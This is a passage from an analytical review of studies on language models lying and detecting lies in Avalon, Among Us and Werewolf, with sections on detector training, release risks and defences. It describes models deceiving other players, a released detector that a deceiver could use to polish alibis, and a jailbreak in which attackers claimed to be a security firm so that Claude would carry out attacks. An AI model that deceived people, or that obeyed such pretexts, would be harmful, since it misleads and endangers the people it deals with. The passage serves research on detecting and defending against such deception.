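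One way to find out would be to run the same game under four conditions, with neither side reasoning about the other's beliefs, only the deceivers doing so, only the detectors, or both. Researchers have rarely done this. Most have instead built a better detector or compared how well a model lies with how well it catches liars.

### Training a detector

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the liars in Avalon, a game in which a hidden "evil" minority tries to sabotage a series of quests. Their simplified version has three good players and two evil ones, and only the evil players know each player's side. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three, and the players vote on it. Each team member then secretly plays a pass or fail card, and a single fail card makes the quest fail. The players discuss the result before the next round.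 One good player, the Investigator, speaks last and tries to name the two evil players.

These 250 games, 1,000 rounds in total, had no human players, and the researchers fixed the roles and quest results in advance. In each round, the four players other than the Investigator each had one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, telling half-truths or gaslighting, and language models wrote statements to match. These 4,000 statements and the Investigator's 1,000 make up the corpus.

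A language model that didn't know the roles also wrote out the Investigator's reasoning for every round. In game 60, for example, the first quest failed. A good player accused one of the evil players, whom we can call Dan, and Dan deflected the accusation. Another good player sounded unsure, and the other evil player talked up his own fitness to lead next. The Investigator's reasoning then has five steps:

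1. For each player, it gives one explanation of his behaviour that assumes he is good and one that assumes he is evil, and picks the more plausible. It decides that Dan is probably evil.
2. It rates each player on a five-point scale of suspicion. Dan gets "strong", the second-highest rating.
3. It records what each player seems to believe.
4. For players under strong or extreme suspicion, it also records what they think about other people's beliefs. It concludes that Dan expects the others to be too unsure of what happened to accuse him yet.
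5. It writes a statement to the group and lists the suspects.

The fourth step is a second-order attribution, like Ben's thought in the coin game that Ann wants him to believe her. The Investigator doesn't always need one. If she and Dan had been the only people on the failed quest, she would know he had played the fail card, because she hadn't.

These traces named both evil players and nobody else by the end of 233 of the 250 games. The quest results alone would have been enough to identify the pair in only 12. In the other 238, guessing among the pairs that fitted the results would have been right about 29% of the time, compared with 93% for the traces, so most of the useful evidence came from what the players said.

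The artificial dialogue may have made evil players too easy to catch. Many tactics were reserved for one side, and the most skilled players used only those. A reader could therefore learn that evil players tend to present facts in a skewed way and catch them by that style, without considering what they want others to believe.

The 93% also comes from the better of two traces that the researchers generated for every round, as chosen by another language model. That model was given the roles, and when both traces met the quality criteria, as they did 79% of the time, it chose the one closer to the truth. Giving it the roles may not have mattered much, because two people who didn't know them made the same choice as the model in 77 and 78 of 79 such cases.

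### What did the training improve?

Saad and colleagues used traces and tactic labels from 225 games to train Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate the traces, then trained it by trial and error, rewarding good answers. They tested it on the remaining 25 games and gave the same task to four much more capable models that they had not trained on the corpus.

| Model | Games in which it named both evil players and nobody else |
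|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 18 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 12 of 25 |
| Two names at random | about 4 of 25 |

Keeping up with Claude Opus 5.5 is impressive for such a small model. But with 25 games, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 86%, so the order of the leading models may be due to luck. The best version was also trained only once. Its training data included hundreds of games from the same source, so it may simply have been better fitted than the others to how evil players talk in this corpus.

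These results don't show whether second-order beliefs helped. Every version of the detector learned to write them, so there is no version without them for comparison. The reward for reasoning at the right depth only penalized writing a second-order belief about a player who wasn't under strong suspicion. It didn't check whether the belief was correct, and a detector that wrote none would have avoided the penalty.

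Most of the visible gain came from changing two other rewards so that they depended on correct judgements of who was evil. Under the original rewards, the detector could earn full marks for filling in both explanations of each player, even if it chose the wrong one, and for rating the evil players as highly suspicious, even if it gave everyone else high ratings too. One version ended up naming about three of the four players in each round. The revised rewards required the detector to choose the right explanation and to rate evil players as more suspicious than good ones. Its success rate rose from 33% to 64%, averaged over three training runs, and the rate for the version that also learned the tactics rose from 48% to 72%.

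The researchers also tested the detectors on 20 games between human players, with six players and some extra roles. They scored each round with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of named players who are evil, and R is the share of evil players who are named. The trained detectors all scored between 0.53 and 0.60, while the untrained model scored 0.43 and 0.46 under two prompts.

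This improvement is smaller than it looks. With two evil players among five candidates, a detector that named everybody in every round would score 0.57. The untrained model scored badly partly because it named so few people. With the same prompt, the best detector from the artificial games caught more liars mainly by accusing more people. It named 2.4 players per round, compared with the untrained model's 1.6, and the share who were evil rose only from 49% to 53%.

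The wording of the prompt affected the model's final verdicts at least as much as training did. Training raised the number of games it judged correctly from 4 out of 20 to 7. Without training, the model got 8 right with the other prompt, but only 1 with a barer version that gave no advice on how to weigh the evidence or how many players to name.

### Thinking about how one looks to others

*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of Avalon, changed only the instructions given to a language model. Under its method, recursive contemplation (ReCon), the model first guesses the other players' roles, reasons privately about the game and drafts a statement. Before speaking, it considers how players on each side would take that statement, and revises both its reasoning and its words.

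The researchers used the full game, in which a good player called Merlin knows who is evil but must hide his identity from the evil side. In one example without ReCon, a model playing Merlin objected to a team by saying that he was Merlin and that the team included an evil player. With ReCon, the model expressed doubts without revealing its identity. This requires Merlin to think about what others will conclude about his knowledge, which is second-order reasoning.

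The good side in this game also needs to conceal things, so a win for that side doesn't reflect lie detection alone. ReCon did help with detection in some cases, though. In one, an evil player argued for replacing a good team member with an evil one for the sake of "balance". A model without ReCon accepted this argument, and one with ReCon rejected it.

Wang and colleagues recognised that ReCon could also help deceivers, but thought it helped the good side more. When neither side used it, the good side won 15.0% of games and the evil side won 85.0%. When both sides used it, the paper reports success rates of 19.4% for the good side and 70.6% for the evil side.

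These figures don't cover games in which only one side uses ReCon. In the same paper's test of speaking styles, ReCon had a success rate of 83.3%. That figure appears to come from games in which only the good side used ReCon, since the researchers normally tested it that way.

| Who used ReCon | How often the good side won |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 15.0% |
| Good side only | 83.3% (apparently) |
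| Both sides | 19.4% |

If this reading is right, ReCon greatly improved the good side's chances when only that side used it, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the evil side used it too. The method would be about as valuable to the deceivers as to their opponents. The comparison is rough, because the figures may come from different language models, and the two success rates for games in which both sides used ReCon add up to only 90%. There is also no figure for games in which only the evil side used it.

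The two sides may have benefited for different reasons. Removing the steps where the model took other players' perspectives hurt the good side most, while removing the revision stage hurt the evil side most. The benefit from revision may have less to do with understanding minds, since any liar can gain from rereading a statement before making it.

Saad and colleagues used a version of ReCon to write half of their candidate traces, and the judge preferred these in 64% of pairs. The traces written with the other method also included second-order beliefs, so this result doesn't show that second-order reasoning helped catch more liars.

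### The same models in both roles

Another approach is to have each model play both roles and compare the results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this in *Among Us* with 18 language models popular in April 2025. They ran 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors, and picked the model for each player at random.

They gave every model two ratings of the kind that chess players have, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. An impostor with rating R_i, facing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, should win with probability:

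E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1,600 should beat crewmates rated 1,500 about 64% of the time. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't, because a loss is more surprising than a win.

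Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models, but as crewmates they were about as good as smaller and simpler models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models were improving deception more than detection.

That may be true, but the ratings measure who wins, and players can win without deceiving or detecting anyone. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, and impostors by killing efficiently or running out the clock. The design also makes differences between crewmates harder to see, because an impostor is one of two on its team, while a crewmate is one of five and needs others to vote with it. Even if models differed equally in both skills, an excellent detector would change its team's results less than an excellent liar would.

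Better deception may not come from understanding other minds better, either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Aidan O'Gara found in a similar game in 2023 that stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, not because they acted differently. A model could become more persuasive just by writing more fluently.

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, tried to measure lying and detection more directly by assessing each statement. In 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, the speaker privately recorded whether each statement was deceptive, and the other players judged it. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. The researchers conclude that language models lie often but detect lies only moderately well.

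The speakers' own labels make this hard to assess. In the table of results by role, werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, but ordinary villagers, who have little reason to lie, called 107 of their 150 deceptive. They seem to have counted caution and omission as deception. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The summary mentions more than 7,000 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, while this table covers 324 statements and puts the werewolves' rate at 76%.

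Listeners judged deceptive 57% of the statements that speakers had called deceptive and 44% of those they had called honest. If half the statements had been deceptive, the listeners would have been right about 57% of the time, slightly better than the 54% typical of people watching videos. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that 71% to 73% of the listeners' accusations were correct, but random accusations would have been correct about as often, because speakers had called about 72% of the judged statements deceptive.

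Such a detector would flag far more honest messages than deceptive ones where lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages were deceptive, it would catch about 29 of them and raise about 420 false alarms.

We also can't tell from this experiment which role the models were better at, because how often a player lies doesn't show how well it lies. The werewolves' victories are some evidence of skill, but we would need to know how often they would win if the villagers voted at random. Which side wins also depends heavily on the set-up. In Mittal's 11 games of Werewolf without a Jester, the villagers won every time.

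*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, including Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf. In Secret Mafia, a small number of models made so many invalid moves that an agent could climb the rankings by surviving its opponents' mistakes. The organisers warn that the rankings may reflect this as much as strategic ability. They have since assembled a fixed set of reliable opponents for testing new agents, with a schedule that balances the roles.

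Together, these experiments give some reason to think the models were better at deceiving than at detecting, but they don't show that modelling beliefs caused the difference. A liar has an advantage even without modelling beliefs, because she knows the truth and chooses what to say, while a detector has to interpret her statements.

### Should developers build agents that model beliefs?

Some arguments for giving agents theory of mind have nothing to do with lying. In Codenames, a cooperative game from the same competition, one player gives her partner a one-word clue that should lead him to several words on a board, so she has to predict how he will interpret it. An assistant that receives an ambiguous instruction has a similar problem, because it has to work out what the speaker meant. Saad and colleagues expect theory of mind to help agents cooperate for this reason, and they argue that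 agents also need it to defend themselves against deception.

But a sales agent that can predict which phrase a buyer will misunderstand can avoid the phrase or use it to mislead the buyer. Saad and colleagues also warn that an attacker can exploit an agent's reasoning about others, much as Ann's double bluff exploits Ben's suspicion.

People who disagree about building such agents may actually disagree about whether deceivers will have the ability anyway. If they will, withholding it from defenders only makes the defenders easier to fool. Some evidence suggests that they will. ReCon is just a set of instructions, so anyone with access to a capable model can use it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave their models the rules of the game but no examples of deception, and the impostors still devised their own deceptions. Developers can't rely on safety training to prevent deception either. Wang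 and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused to write a deceptive message when asked directly, but wrote one when the same deception was part of a game of Avalon.

This argument supports giving defenders a general ability to reason about beliefs, but it doesn't justify everything a developer might do with that ability. An AI agent selling cars may need to understand what a customer is asking for, but it doesn't need a running record of what she has failed to notice about the car. Developers can often limit what an agent learns about its targets and what they reward it for, even if they can't limit how well it reasons.

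### Releasing only the detector's side

Researchers might also publish lie-detection tools but withhold those that could help a model deceive. Saad and colleagues argue that their traces are safe to release because all of them are written from the Investigator's point of view and none contains a plan to deceive. They accept that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive statements in the corpus, about 1,600 of which use tactics reserved for evil players. They released these statements too, so that other researchers can check which kinds of deception a detector has to recognise.

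However, a detector's reasoning is also useful to a liar, who can learn what to avoid from a trace that explains why Dan looked guilty. The researchers have also released the detector, so a deceiver could write ten versions of an alibi, run them all through it and use the one it judges least suspicious, without having to understand anyone's mind. The deceivers in the simulated bargaining game used their knowledge of the receiver's alarm in much the same way.

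Developers could make this harder by keeping a detector private and limiting how often anyone can query it. But other researchers would then struggle to find out whom it wrongly accuses, which matters if people use it to judge real customers or employees.

For now, this release probably adds little to what deceivers can already do. The detector did no better than Claude Opus 5.5 on artificial dialogue and was unreliable on human games, so a deceiver who wanted to practice against a detector could use an ordinary chatbot. A detector that worked well on real conversations would be more concerning.

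### Checking claims instead of motives

A defender can sometimes check what the other party says instead of trying to infer their motives. Saad and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was testing defences. Claude then carried out their attacks. Requiring proof that the owner of each system had agreed to the test would be more reliable than trying to judge the attackers' motives from their messages, because their story was plausible.

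An agent that checks claims, like Ben when he can look in both boxes, doesn't have to out-reason the liar. It also doesn't have to speculate about the motives of honest users, who may resent the speculation or be harmed when it is wrong.

But many deceptions don't contain a false claim to check. In *AVCORP*, only about 8% of the statements that used tactics reserved for evil players used one from the category for knowingly false claims. Far more relied on selective evidence, misleading emphasis or omission. The researchers and their language models chose these tactics, so we can't infer from the proportion how real liars behave. But the Llama models in the text version of Among Us also told few outright falsehoods. To catch a true but misleading statement, a listener has to ask what the speaker wants her to conclude and what else she would need to know.

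It isn't clear whether such statements are harder for language models to catch. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that omissions escape notice more easily than fabrications, but in their own table, listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications.

Claims about the future are also hard to check because there is no record to look up. But if a negotiator promises to support a partner next month, a defender can ask whether keeping the promise would be in the negotiator's interest. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a similar method, which translates the proposals in a negotiation into a logical form, calculates how much they would be worth to the players, and combines the result with features of the text. When it flagged a human message as deceptive, it was usually right, whereas a language model given the same task flagged many truthful messages.

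This method still takes the other party's interests into account, but it doesn't require estimating what he thinks she believes. It might miss someone who lies for a reason that the calculation leaves out, such as revenge. Alon and colleagues' anomaly detector needs no explanation of the deceiver's behaviour at all, but it produces the false alarms described earlier.

When the suspected liar is a language model, its developer can also examine its internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso recorded this activity in Phi-4 while it followed instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They applied the classifier to the game Among Us. Given one deceptive output and one honest one, it would rank the deceptive one as more suspicious about 99% of the time. For outright lies, the figure was 94%.

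These results are far better than those of any detector that reads only what players say. However, deception in these games overlapped heavily with being an impostor, so the classifier may partly have recognised the model's role. A real deceiver might not have such an obvious role. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company dealing with another company's agent would not normally have.

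A defender without that access could combine the other methods and reserve questions about motive for claims it can't check. *Should I Trust You?* suggests that a tool could interrupt a user when a proposal looks suspicious and let the user question whoever made it. An honest negotiator flagged by mistake would then have to answer a question rather than face an accusation.
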